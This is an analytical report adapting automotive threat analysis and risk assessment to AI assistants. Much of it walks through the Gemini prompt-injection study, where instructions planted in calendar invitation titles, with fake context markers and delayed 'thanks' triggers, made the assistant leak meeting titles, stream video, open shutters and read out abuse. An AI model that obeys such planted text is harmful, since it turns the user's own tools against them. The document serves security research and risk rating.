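# Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) for Generative AI Assistants: Rating Attacks by Practicality and Outcome

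## From cars to AI assistants: the method and what it is applied to

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a procedure for deciding which possible attacks on a system deserve attention first. Analysts list what an attacker could do, rate each attack for the harm it would cause and how easily someone could carry it out, combine the two ratings into a single risk level, and decide what to do about it. Carmakers use the procedure on brakes, door locks and the software that connects them. In August 2025, three researchers in Israel adapted the automotive procedure to AI assistants. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates 14 attacks on the assistants that Google builds on its Gemini language models, and classes most of the attacks as high risk or worse.

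An AI assistant here means a product, built on a language model, that reads a user's data and acts through tools such as email, calendar and home controls. The attacks in the Gemini study reach the assistant as ordinary text, such as the title of a calendar invitation. Whether a method designed for brake controllers can rate these attacks sensibly depends on what it measures.

### Why carmakers rate attacks in advance

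A modern car contains a network of small computers, called electronic control units, that exchange sensor readings and commands. Most of this traffic runs over the Controller Area Network (CAN), whose messages carry no proof of who sent them. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) attributes this to limited bandwidth and the computation that authentication would require. A device that reaches the network can therefore read every message and overwrite the ones it selects. This mattered less when an attacker had to open up the car to reach the network, but mobile data connections, Bluetooth and internet-connected entertainment systems removed that obstacle.

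Academic teams published attacks on production cars in 2010 and 2011, but the attack best known outside the field came in 2015, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely broke into an unaltered Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and from there reached the transmission and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Nassi and colleagues credit the Jeep attack and the two earlier papers with changing how people saw connected-car security, and say they want their own paper to do the same for language models.

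Regulators responded with UN Regulation No. 155. According to *Three landmark UN vehicle regulations enter into force* (2021), a notice from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, it took effect in 54 countries on 22 January 2021 and was the first international regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. Newsfile reported that in the European Union it would apply to all new vehicle types from July 2022 and to every newly produced vehicle from July 2024.

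UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current consolidated text, makes risk assessment a condition of sale. An authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not performed an exhaustive risk assessment. An annex lists the threats that the assessment must cover, including spoofed messages and malicious messages on the vehicle's internal network. When the authority runs its own tests, inspectors must concentrate their sampling on the risks that the assessment rated high. If an attack is rated too low, both the engineers and the inspectors can therefore miss it.

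A method to go with the obligation came in August 2021, when the International Organization for Standardization and SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, published the standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It replaced a 2016 SAE guidebook. According to *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021), the industry sees the standard as a way to satisfy the regulation. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, complain that it specifies what engineers should do but not how. It does not define exactly what the rating values mean, for example, so firms and researchers use their own scales. This looseness makes the procedure fairly easy to apply to other products, and Lautenbach and colleagues expect their version, HEAVENS 2.0, to suit medical devices and industrial systems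 after minor recalibration.

### The seven activities

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list seven activities in the automotive TARA. Analysts identify the assets and the threats to them, rate the harm, trace the routes an attacker could take, rate how feasible each route is, work out a risk value and decide how to treat the risk. A forged braking message can serve as an example for all seven. Abouelnaga and Jakobs use this example for the first two activities; the attack paths and ratings after that are illustrative.

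Analysts first draw a boundary around what they want to assess, normally a vehicle function rather than a single part. In *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, Xie and Wang (2026) assess "unlocking with a Bluetooth key". They include the car's USB and diagnostic ports in the function's surroundings because an attacker could get in through them, even though neither port is used for unlocking. In the example here, the function is braking.

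**Asset identification.** An asset is anything that has value or contributes to value, and that has security properties an attacker could compromise. The basic properties are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (it is there when needed). Here the asset is the stream of messages to the brake controller, and the property at stake is integrity. Analysts also record the damage scenario at this step, which ISO/SAE defines as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. Road users include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and the vehicle's owner. In the example, the car brakes fully at high speed without the driver's request and collides with another vehicle.

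The first version of HEAVENS assessed attacks mainly from the manufacturer's viewpoint. According to Lautenbach and colleagues, the standard puts the road user's viewpoint first so that different organisations should arrive at similar results for similar threats.

**Threat scenario identification.** A threat scenario is a potential cause of the damage, stated as the compromise of an asset. For example, someone forges CAN messages to the brake controller, which compromises the integrity of the messages and therefore of the braking function. A later step covers how the attacker gets onto the network. Separating causes from consequences is useful because one threat can lead to several kinds of damage, and several threats can lead to the same kind. Experts can find threat scenarios through discussion or by applying a checklist to each asset. The best-known checklist, STRIDE, covers spoofing,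 tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

**Impact rating.** Analysts then rate the damage scenario's safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences on a four-level scale from negligible to severe. An unprompted emergency stop on a motorway could kill people, so its safety impact is severe. The rating does not depend on who the attacker is, because the collision does the same harm whether a teenager or an intelligence service caused it.

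**Attack path analysis.** An attack path is a set of deliberate actions that brings about the threat scenario. Some analysts build an attack tree, which branches down from the attacker's goal into ways of reaching it. Others work up from known weaknesses. Xie and Wang trace a route from each external interface to the asset. For the brakes, an attacker might plug a device into the diagnostic port inside the car and send forged messages, or break into the entertainment system over the mobile network and use it to reach the internal network.

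**Attack feasibility rating.** Each path then receives one of four ratings, from very low to high, according to the effort it requires. The standard offers three example approaches. One adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attack requires. Another uses part of CVSS, the common severity score for software vulnerabilities. The simplest is based only on how close the attacker has to be, and it rates the mobile-network path high and the diagnostic-port path very low. Breier and Hou object that this approach and the CVSS-based one give every attack that needs physical access the lowest rating, however badly the manufacturer has protected the component.

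**Risk value determination.** The analyst combines impact and feasibility into a risk value, a whole number from 1 to 5, usually with a table called a risk matrix. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the analyst can use the feasibility of the easiest one. In the matrix that Lautenbach and colleagues propose, the forged brake message gets a 5 because its impact is severe and its feasibility is high. If the diagnostic port were the only way in, the value would be 3 in that matrix but 2 in the standard's own example matrix, so the choice of table can change the result.

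**Risk treatment decision.** The manufacturer can avoid a risk (by dropping the feature), reduce it, share it (by insurance, say) or retain it and record why that is acceptable. Few manufacturers could retain a risk value of 5 for the brakes, so the natural choice is to reduce it by requiring the brake controller to act only on authenticated messages. Lautenbach and colleagues propose a similar remedy in a worked example about a truck's speed limiter. Spoofing an input signal to the engine controller has high feasibility. Its impact is major, chiefly because the truck may stop working and the fleet owner may lose money. The risk value is 5, and the resulting goal is to authenticate the signals.

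The impact and feasibility ratings stay separate until the sixth activity. Two teams could therefore work on them independently, and a mistake in one would not affect the other. Someone who doubts a final risk value can also check which of the two ratings is causing the problem.

### Feasibility is not probability

ISO/SAE define attack feasibility as an attribute of an attack path, namely the ease of carrying out its actions successfully. An attack can be easy whether or not anyone ever attempts it, so the feasibility column of a TARA is not a probability, even though people usually think of risk as harm weighed by probability.

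To estimate the probability of the forged brake message, an analyst would need a record of past attacks or a model of the people who might try one. A car that is still in design has no such record. The possible attackers are hard to model because Abouelnaga and Jakobs list motives as different as injuring a driver, insurance fraud, gaining a reputation as a hacker, getting through traffic faster, stealing a competitor's specifications and mass terrorism. Nobody knows how many people have each motive or what would make them choose this particular car. When a manufacturer closes one route, some attackers will also move to another, so the frequency of any single attack depends partly on how difficult the others are. Effort is easier to reason about, because engineers can use the design to discuss how many weeks an attack would take, with what tools and how much inside information, without knowing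 who the attacker is.

The drawback is that a feasibility rating leaves out some of what determines how often attacks succeed, including motive and detection. To measure how much detection can matter, ud din and Ahmed fed false position readings into a simulated lane-keeping system. They moved the car up to 1.25 metres sideways, although it had only 0.9 metres to the edge of its lane. They had built the false readings to resemble normal traffic, and no monitor raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time during the attack. Cruder attacks, such as random values or replayed recordings, set off alarms between 66% and 100% of the time. Yet the standard calculation gave the stealthy attack and four of the crude ones the same maximum risk value, so ud din and Ahmed propose adding the measured detection rate to the formula.

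The feasibility of an attack can also change when the car does not. Breier and Hou point out that the first person to break a type of chip may need weeks or months to characterise it, while later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. A feasibility rating is therefore a judgement about a particular date and kind of attacker.

The field's vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Xie and Wang describe the TARA as assessing the "occurrence probability" of threats, but they score effort. Abouelnaga and Jakobs refer to an attack path's likelihood. Nassi and colleagues use "likelihood" and "practicality" for the same score, and its top label is "very likely". That label means an attack would be very easy. It doesn't estimate how many users will suffer one, so "practicality score" is the safer name.

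### How an assistant handles a user's data

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation, one fragment at a time. By itself, it can only produce text. The assistant is the software around the model. It gives the model the user's data, turns some of the model's output into actions and keeps a memory.

In the Gemini assistants of early 2025, as Nassi and colleagues describe them, a central model called the orchestrator planned the steps a request needed. It called on specialised components, or agents, each with its own tools. The calendar agent had tools to list, create, change and delete events. When a user asked what was on that week, the orchestrator called the calendar agent, which ran its listing tool and returned the titles and times as text. That text joined the user's question in the model's context, which is all the input the model uses to compose a reply. If the user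 then wanted a meeting cancelled, the model generated a command in a set format, and the surrounding software recognised it and ran the deletion tool. Other agents handled email, files, maps, home appliances and, on Android phones, opening other apps.

An assistant's short-term memory is the conversation itself, so text that enters early can affect everything the model produces later in the session. Its long-term memory persists between sessions and holds facts and preferences the user has saved, along with information from the user's files, emails and meetings.

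The weak point is the model's context, where commands and data are not strictly separated. In an ordinary calendar program, the programmer decides beforehand which inputs count as commands, and the program treats an event's title only as text to display. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the calendar titles as a single sequence of text, and it computes each next word from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers between the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority over retrieved text. This training changes what the model tends to do but doesn't guarantee it, so an attacker can search for wording that resembles the privileged part of the sequence. The invitation titles in the Gemini study used such wording. They opened with imitation markers indicating that the list of events had ended and instructions followed,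 and they closed with another that mimicked the start of the user's own prompt.

Having the model disregard every instruction in retrieved text would not work either, because people want an assistant that can read a colleague's email and do what the colleague asks. Whether a sentence in an email is a legitimate request or a hijacking depends on what the user would want, which cannot be determined from any marker in the text.

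This resembles the CAN network, where a brake controller acts on any well-formed message regardless of its origin. Authentication would let the brake controller reject forged messages, but it would not protect the assistant in the same way, because a malicious invitation may come from the person it appears to come from. Verifying the sender's identity would not reveal that the title contains commands.

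### Prompt injection and promptware

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by supplying text that makes the model depart from what its developer or user intended. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application, for example to push a shop's chatbot into granting a discount. The victim in that case is the shop. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read for someone else, such as an email, an invitation or a web page. The assistant follows the instructions as if the user had given them, and the user is the victim. Nassi and colleagues credit Kai Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect form in a 2023 paper.

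In one demonstration from the Gemini study, the researchers sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the model to act as a home-control agent, wait, and open the window once the user typed "thank you", "thanks", "sure" or "great". The user later asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, and the calendar agent included the title in its results. When the user thanked the assistant, the window in the apartment opened.

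The delay let the attack get around restrictions in Google's design. Only the orchestrator could launch agents, and each agent's working context stayed private, so a calendar agent under an attacker's influence could not call the home-control agent directly. But the calendar agent still had to pass its output to the orchestrator, and the planted text went with it. The user's polite reply then triggered that text in the one component that could launch the other agents.

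The automotive terms fit this case fairly well. The damage scenario is a burglar climbing in through the open window. The threat scenario is planted text corrupting the assistant's session. The attack path starts with the invitation, passes through the user's question and then the user's "thanks", and ends at the home-control tool.

Nassi and colleagues call attacks of this kind promptware, which they define as prompts engineered to behave like malware. The prompt may be text, an image or a sound, and it acts while the model is in use, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the model's training. The comparison with malware is based on earlier experiments in which prompts behaved like known types of malicious programs. Some copied themselves from one email assistant to the next like a worm, some extracted private data, and some received further commands from a remote server.

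### Why rate assistants as carmakers rate cars

Nassi and colleagues turned to a formal risk assessment because they thought industry had misjudged these attacks. They argue that companies saw attacks on machine-learning systems as low risk because they believed an attacker would need specialised expertise in adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs that make models fail), expensive resources such as clusters of graphics processors, and inside access to the model. These beliefs closely match three factors that carmakers already score when they rate feasibility: expertise, equipment and knowledge of the target. The automotive method therefore gave the researchers a way to contest the low rating one factor at a time. In the invitation attacks, the attacker needed the victim's email address, a laptop and a fairly simple prompt.

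A similar argument has recently arisen in car security. Earlier stealthy attacks on vehicle sensors relied on confidential design data, so their feasibility was rated low. Then ud din and Ahmed built an equivalent attack using only recorded network traffic, and the rating rose to high. The car had not become weaker, but analysts had overestimated what an attacker needed to know.

The claim about industry opinion is less well supported than the attacks are. Nassi and colleagues cite two papers for it, from 2020 and 2023. Both cover machine-learning security across industry and appeared before Google put Gemini into its assistants, so they are weak evidence of what companies thought about assistants in 2025. Google treated the findings as high priority after receiving them, although it still called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement.

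The study also gives other reasons for the low rating: overconfidence in the security of deployed systems, the failure of many academic attacks outside the laboratory, and the small number of attacks seen in the wild. Demonstrations against Google's live products are a fair answer to the first two. A feasibility score cannot refute the third, because an attack can be very easy and still be rare.

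## Setting the scope: whose assets, which attackers, which threats

Nassi and colleagues, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, applied the method to three products: the Gemini web application, the Gemini mobile application and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They attacked only their own accounts to avoid affecting anyone else's data or home, so the person playing the victim always knew about the attack in advance. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that the software acted on the planted text but weaker evidence of how real users would behave, although the behaviour the attacks rely on (asking about the week's meetings, then saying thanks) is ordinary enough.

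The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme. Google asked for 90 days to build defences before publication. The ratings describe the assistants as they were in early 2025, when Google's protections either failed against these attacks or were not yet in place.

### A person in place of a vehicle

An automotive TARA starts from a vehicle function and the road users it could harm, whereas Nassi and colleagues start from the assistant's user, a private individual with a Gmail account and a Google Calendar. This person may share files with friends and colleagues, and lets the assistant read email, schedule meetings and control appliances at home. An asset is anything that matters to the user's safety, security or privacy.

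The study sorts the assets into four groups. The first is personal data, which covers whatever the assistant can read, such as emails, photos, contacts, files and calendar entries. The second is applications the assistant can control, including the web browser, because an attacker could use it to send data out. The third, which the study calls the user's "mode and mood", covers live video and speech, current location and state of mind. The fourth is devices, which covers the phone or laptop that runs the assistant and any connected appliance.

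Mood fits awkwardly into the automotive scheme. Forging brake messages compromises their integrity, but it is hard to say which property of a person's mood an attacker compromises by making the assistant read out an insult, and the study does not specify one. Most of its 14 threats are named after outcomes, such as opening the windows, and each is listed with the route an attacker would take.

Carmakers keep the cause of an attack separate from the damage, whereas this list combines them. This makes the list easy to read, but the same weakness appears many times because a planted invitation can lead to a dozen outcomes, so a single fix could remove most of the list.

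### Attackers who need an email address

Nassi and colleagues describe adversaries by what they want. A spouse or employer may want to know the user's location, and a burglar may want a window opened. Marketers and political campaigns want to push their messages, a detective or colleague may want the user's data, and an obsessive fan or an enemy may want live video.

The list of example attackers omits ordinary fraudsters, who would have reason to phish for card numbers, and none of the listed aims explains why anyone would delete the victim's meetings. These gaps barely affect the ratings, because neither the impact rating nor the practicality score depends on motive. The ratings do depend on the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's email address, can send an email or an invitation, and has no expertise in adversarial machine learning.

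The study covers only targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the victim and the outcome beforehand. These attacks can still have many victims, because sending the same invitation to more addresses takes almost no extra effort. The study excludes attacks that use text planted for anyone to encounter. An attacker could hide instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and reach anyone whose assistant looks for somewhere to eat nearby. The researchers warn about such attacks but do not rate them.

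They also do not rate attacks on assistants that process incoming messages without being asked, for example to summarise notifications. The attacks they do rate work only after the user asks the assistant something. They call this "1/2-click" activation, arguing that people check their meetings and email so often that the requirement offers little protection.

### From an invitation to a leak

For example, to steal a user's meeting details, the attacker sent the user two calendar invitations with instructions in their titles. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. The calendar agent then fetched the events, and both titles entered the conversation along with those of genuine events.

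The first title made the assistant include a web address in its reply, with the names of the user's events written into the address. The data had not yet left the conversation. The second title contained an instruction to open that address once the user thanked the assistant. When the user did so, the phone's browser loaded the page and sent the full address to a server that logs requests, so the attacker could read the titles of six meetings.

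The calendar accepted an invitation, the assistant read out events, and the browser opened a link. They are all supposed to do these things, so no step involved breaking into anything. The user had no reason to think that saying "thanks" would give permission to open a web page.

### Five classes, 14 threats

Nassi and colleagues group the threats by how far the planted text gets.

| Class | What the attacker gains | Threats |
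|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Influence over replies in one session | Toxic content, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Influence over replies in later sessions | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Tools of the agent that read the planted text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Tools of a different agent | Opening windows, turning on the boiler, switching lights |
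| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, stealing meeting details, stealing emails, spreading a worm |

Short-term context poisoning affects what the assistant says until the session ends. In one demonstration, the assistant read out invented bad news from a doctor followed by abuse, and in another it recommended that the user invest in a crowdfunding project. Long-term memory poisoning writes the attacker's text into Gemini's "Saved Info" memory, so the attacker does not have to plant it again.

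In the remaining classes, the assistant takes actions. Tool misuse involves a single agent, as when the calendar agent read a planted title and then deleted a random event with its own deletion tool. In automatic agent invocation, the agent that reads the planted text triggers a different agent, as when a calendar entry triggered the home-control agent. Automatic app invocation extends the attack to apps outside the assistant. Gemini's Utilities agent can launch apps on a phone, which lets the attacker take advantage of those apps' permissions. For example, a planted invitation could start Zoom and put the user on camera in the attacker's meeting. This works only on Android, because the operating system must let the assistant start other apps.

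Short-term context poisoning is also the first step in every other class of attack, so the classes are nested. An attack belongs to the class that describes the furthest point it reaches.

According to the abstract, the researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, but their descriptions support 11. They did not repeat the disinformation attack. On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair credit it to the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had already shown that planted text could make Gemini write to its saved memory. The phishing scenario extends the spam demonstration. An assistant that displays a link chosen by an attacker could as easily display one to a fake login page, though nobody tested whether users would enter their passwords.

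The worm requires a longer inference. The researchers reason from the email theft that planted text could also collect the victim's contacts and write new emails containing the same instructions. Cohen and Nassi had built such a worm against other email assistants, but none of the Gemini demonstrations made the assistant send an email.

Some of the 11 are also narrower than their names suggest. The email theft captured a subject line, not the message body. The location came from the phone's internet address, which usually points to a town or district rather than a street. The study describes windows opening, but WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. The harm rating assumes an open window, but a raised shutter only exposes the room, and a burglar would still have to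 get through the glass.

It is also easy to overestimate how broadly the study tested these threats. Its summary table pairs most threats with only one of the three assistants, and the attack on calendar events is the only one of the researchers' own that it lists against the web application. The table also lists a shared Google document as the route for the first four threats, but according to the text, the researchers ran the short-term demonstrations through calendar titles. The experiments therefore clearly support invitations and emails as routes, but provide much less support for documents. The study reports no success rates for any of these routes.

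The count of 14 threats is partly a choice. The list separates the file download from the location, although both came from the same planted text, which opened a single web page. It also separates the windows, the boiler and the lights, which differ only in which appliance the assistant switched. But it counts adding and deleting events as one threat, although the researchers demonstrated both. Unlocking a door is among the burglar's aims but is not on the list. Someone else could reasonably arrive at 10 or 20 threats from the same experiments, and any percentage of threats above a given risk level would change with the count.

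### Sorting by stage instead

A kill chain describes an intrusion as a series of stages, so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known version for computer networks in 2011. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to attacks on language-model applications. Nassi co-wrote the paper, so it continues the same research programme and is not an outside check on it.

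Their chain has seven stages. The first is initial access, when planted text enters the model's context. The second is privilege escalation, when the text gets the model to do something its training or instructions would normally prevent. In reconnaissance, the text gets the model to report which data and tools are within reach. Persistence means the attack survives beyond a single exchange, and command and control means the attacker can keep sending new orders. In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, apps or people. The last stage, actions on objective, is the harm itself. An attack can skip or merge stages, and Brodt and colleagues present the chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy".

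Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in a shorter essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the kill chain to the attack that streamed a user's video over Zoom. The title of the calendar invitation provided initial access. The model carried out the instructions because the action was delayed until a later message. The invitation stayed in the calendar, which counts as persistence. Launching Zoom was lateral movement, and streaming the video was the objective. The attack involved no reconnaissance or command and control, so it covers five of the seven stages.

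The two schemes differ on persistence. The Gemini study calls short-term context poisoning transient because its effect ends with the session. Brodt and colleagues classify the same calendar invitation as persistent because its text can take effect again whenever the assistant retrieves it. They call this retrieval-dependent persistence and distinguish it from poisoned saved memory, which enters every conversation whatever the user asks. Their description seems better here, because closing the session does not remove the invitation, and asking about the same week the next day could trigger it again.

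Stages cannot replace outcomes in risk assessment, though, because an analyst has no impact to rate until the last stage. A planted memory that never leads to anything harms nobody. Stages are more useful for choosing defences. If the assistant could not launch apps after reading outside content, all six threats in the app class would fail at lateral movement, and the defender would not have to consider them one by one.

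Brodt and colleagues also used the chain to compare 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 did, and so did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The total is 22, although the abstract gives "at least twenty-one". None of the 36 went beyond five stages. Lateral movement appears in none of the 2023 cases, three from 2024 and eight from the latest period. Reconnaissance appears only once, in an experiment from August 2024.

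Command and control through prompts alone is almost as rare, with two cases. In October 2024, Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new instructions from a public code-hosting site. An attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 did something similar within a session. In several other cases, the planted text only started ordinary malware, which then took over.

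The trend is probably real, but we can't tell from the 36 cases how common such attacks are. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and most are demonstrations by researchers. Assistants also gained memory, tools and access to other apps over the same three years, so researchers had more stages to reach. An attack with more stages isn't necessarily worse. Someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency in three stages, and another three-stage attack ran the attacker's code through the programming agent Devin.

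### What calendar settings block

The claim that an attacker needs only an email address holds only if the invitation reaches the victim's calendar. Users can have Google Calendar add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Google announced the known-senders option in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* defines a known sender as someone in the user's contacts or organisation, or someone the user has interacted with before.

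The known-senders setting would keep out a marketer, or a burglar who has never been in touch with the victim, but not a spouse, an employer or a colleague. Nassi and colleagues make this point and add two others. They think most people keep the default setting, which they take to be permissive. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could put people off choosing it. Both points are plausible, but the study has no data on what settings people use.

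The default is also less predictable than it was. In March 2026, Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, announced that Brown University was switching its accounts from "From everyone" to known senders because of a worldwide increase in calendar phishing. An organisation can set such a default, although Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* says that users can override it. Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar* reports that from August 2026 administrators can also restrict which options users get, and that "From everyone" remains the default. Yet Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says that, by default, events appear automatically only if the user has interacted with the sender before. The most likely explanation is that the default varies between accounts,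 in which case a stranger with an email address can reach some calendars and not others.

Attackers can still use other routes when calendar settings are strict. The researchers repeated the video attack through the subject line of an email, and they stole email subjects the same way. In June 2026, SafeBreach (2026) published a follow-up in which Or Yair bypassed the defences Google had built after the first study. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that the planted text this time arrived in ordinary app notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Slack, which calendar settings do not affect. Yair also poisoned Gemini's long-term memory, demonstrating a class of attack for which the team had previously relied on Rehberger's work. Google has since mitigated these attacks too.

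The calendar objection therefore weakens the case for one route more than the general claim. If the setting is strict, an attacker needs an earlier exchange with the victim or a different channel, and some channels require a phone number or a shared workspace instead of an email address.

### People and organisations outside the boundary

The automotive standard considers harm to road users, including pedestrians, while the Gemini study considers only harm to the account holder. Yet if the assistant opens a window, everyone who lives in the apartment is exposed, and a stolen email can contain other people's words as well as the user's. The clearest case is the worm, which also harms the people it spreads to, but Nassi and colleagues give it the same impact rating as the theft of one user's emails. Following the automotive standard more closely would have meant counting the harm to those contacts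 too.

Organisations are also missing, although they use the same kind of assistant. Of the 21 most recent cases that Brodt and colleagues list, six involve workplace assistants. Among the six is GeminiJack, in which an attacker could make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak corporate data by sharing a document or a calendar invitation, without the victim clicking anything. Another is ForcedLeak, in which researchers paid $5 for an expired web domain that Salesforce's assistant still trusted and used it to extract customer records. Seven more cases involve coding assistants, which may hold a company's credentials and can run programs.

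The study assesses risk only for private users, which is legitimate because every TARA needs a boundary. But a company deciding whether to give its staff an assistant could not adopt the study's risk levels as they are. The private user's four groups of assets do not include customer records, source code or credentials, and losing these can harm thousands of people who never used the assistant. The company would have to list its own assets, rate the harm again, and check whether its administrators' settings make the attacks harder to deliver.

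## Rating the outcome: how impact levels are assigned

Nassi and colleagues rate the same four kinds of harm as carmakers do (safety, financial, operational and privacy), but redefine the levels to suit someone with an email account and a smart home instead of a car. Which threats rank highest depends largely on these definitions.

### The automotive scale

Automotive impact ratings are negligible, moderate, major and severe. The safety levels come from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, which deals with dangerous malfunctions. A crash therefore gets the same safety rating whether a faulty part or an attacker caused it. HEAVENS 2.0 follows this standard. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list its safety levels as no injuries, light or moderate injuries, severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and fatal or possibly fatal injuries.

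The other categories leave more to the analyst's judgment. For example, *Vehicular Platoon Communication*, a survey of attacks on vehicles that travel in close formation, defines moderate operational damage as partial degradation of a vehicle function. The analyst still has to decide how much degradation counts as partial.

*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), published before the final standard, rates two headlamp failures. If the lamp goes out unexpectedly, the safety impact is major. If the driver can't switch it on, the safety impact is only moderate, because this is less dangerous than losing the light while driving at night. In both cases, the operational impact is major because the driver has to take the car to a mechanic, and the financial and privacy impacts are negligible. Analysts rate damage scenarios rather than components because the same broken part gets different safety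 ratings in different circumstances.

The standard doesn't specify how much weight each category should have. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, gives this as its reason for rating only safety and operational harm. Analysts may also add categories. Breier and Hou mention categories for a manufacturer's own assets, and *SoK* adds one called "accuracy", which gives attacks on a chosen target a higher impact rating. The accuracy category seems questionable, since it describes the attack more than the harm.

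With this much left open, two competent teams can disagree. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) report in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* that inconsistent evaluation is a common problem, based on their work in industry and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. Anyone who adapts the method to a new product faces the same problem with less past practice to rely on.

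### Five levels for an assistant's user

The Gemini study's scale has five levels, from negligible (0) to critical (4). The thresholds below follow *TARA Framework*, a web tool that implements the study's method. The tool probably comes from the same team, since its address includes the name of AdMin, the research group that Nassi heads according to Lawfare's *Ben Nassi*.

| Level | Safety | Privacy | Financial | Operational |
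|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Negligible | No effect | No data exposed | No loss | No effect |
| 1 Minor | Minor mental effect | Non-sensitive data | Under $100 | Easy to reverse |
| 2 Moderate | Significant mental effect | Location | Under $1,000 | Some effort to reverse |
| 3 Severe | Physical safety affected | Important information | Under $10,000 | Significant effort to reverse |
| 4 Critical | Threat to life | Sensitive data or video | Over $10,000 | Loss of the capability |

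The impact score is the highest of the four ratings. Some automotive analysts use the same rule. In *Vehicular Platoon Communication*, one severe category makes the whole impact severe. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) applies the rule one step later, calculating a risk level for each category and then keeping the highest. Both methods give the same risk level as long as a higher impact never produces a lower risk.

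The labels are easy to confuse with the automotive ones because "severe" is the highest level for a car but the second-highest for an assistant. The Gemini study rates an injury that doesn't threaten life as severe, while a carmaker would probably rate it as major or moderate.

A bigger change is that safety now includes mental harm. The automotive levels describe physical injuries, but an assistant mostly produces words, so a scale limited to injuries would miss much of what an attacker can do. Nassi and colleagues put mental effects at the minor and moderate levels and physical effects above them, so purely psychological harm can't score above moderate. In the toxic-content demonstration, the assistant read out an invented diagnosis and then urged the user to commit suicide, and they rated the safety impact as moderate. This seems about right for most users, who would be upset but would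 probably realise that something had gone wrong with the assistant. But a single rating for a typical user doesn't cover someone already at risk of suicide, for whom the same words could threaten life, which would make the impact critical.

### Three threats worked through

Nassi and colleagues rate the safety impact of opened windows as severe because burglars could get in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home without consent. The operational impact is minor, since the user can close the windows without special effort, and the financial impact is negligible. The overall score is the highest of these four ratings, so it is critical. The demonstration only raised shutters, but the score would be the same because that still exposes the room to a camera.

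When an attack leaks meeting titles, the privacy impact is severe and the other three impacts are negligible, so the score is severe. If the attacker steals emails instead, the privacy impact rises to critical. The higher rating depends on the difference between "important" and "sensitive" information, which is largely a matter of judgement. The one email subject line the researchers captured is not obviously more private than the six meeting titles, since a meeting title could reveal an illness or a job interview. The researchers seem to have rated email theft by what an attacker could eventually reach, not by what they obtained themselves.

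Deleting calendar events has a minor operational impact and negligible impact in the other categories, so its score is minor. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that the user might miss a meeting, but the operational scale measures how hard the deletion is to undo, not how important the event was. A user who notices the deletion can easily restore the entry, but this doesn't help if the event was a court hearing the day before. The demonstration deleted a random event, and a minor rating is probably fair for most people's calendars. An attacker who could choose the event might do much more damage.

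The ratings also depend on how far the analyst follows the consequences. For the opened windows, the safety rating accounts for a burglary but the financial rating does not, although a burglar would presumably steal something. The spam demonstration told the user to invest in a crowdfunding project, but its financial impact is rated negligible, which seems to assume that the user would not pay. For phishing, the researchers do assume that the user enters card details, and they rate the financial impact as moderate because payments above $200 typically require a PIN in many countries.

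*Vehicular Platoon Communication* rates its attacks on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and that rule would be sensible here too. Applying it evenly would raise the financial ratings of both the windows and the spam. The windows would still score critical, but the spam could move from minor to moderate, because a gullible user might well pledge more than $100.

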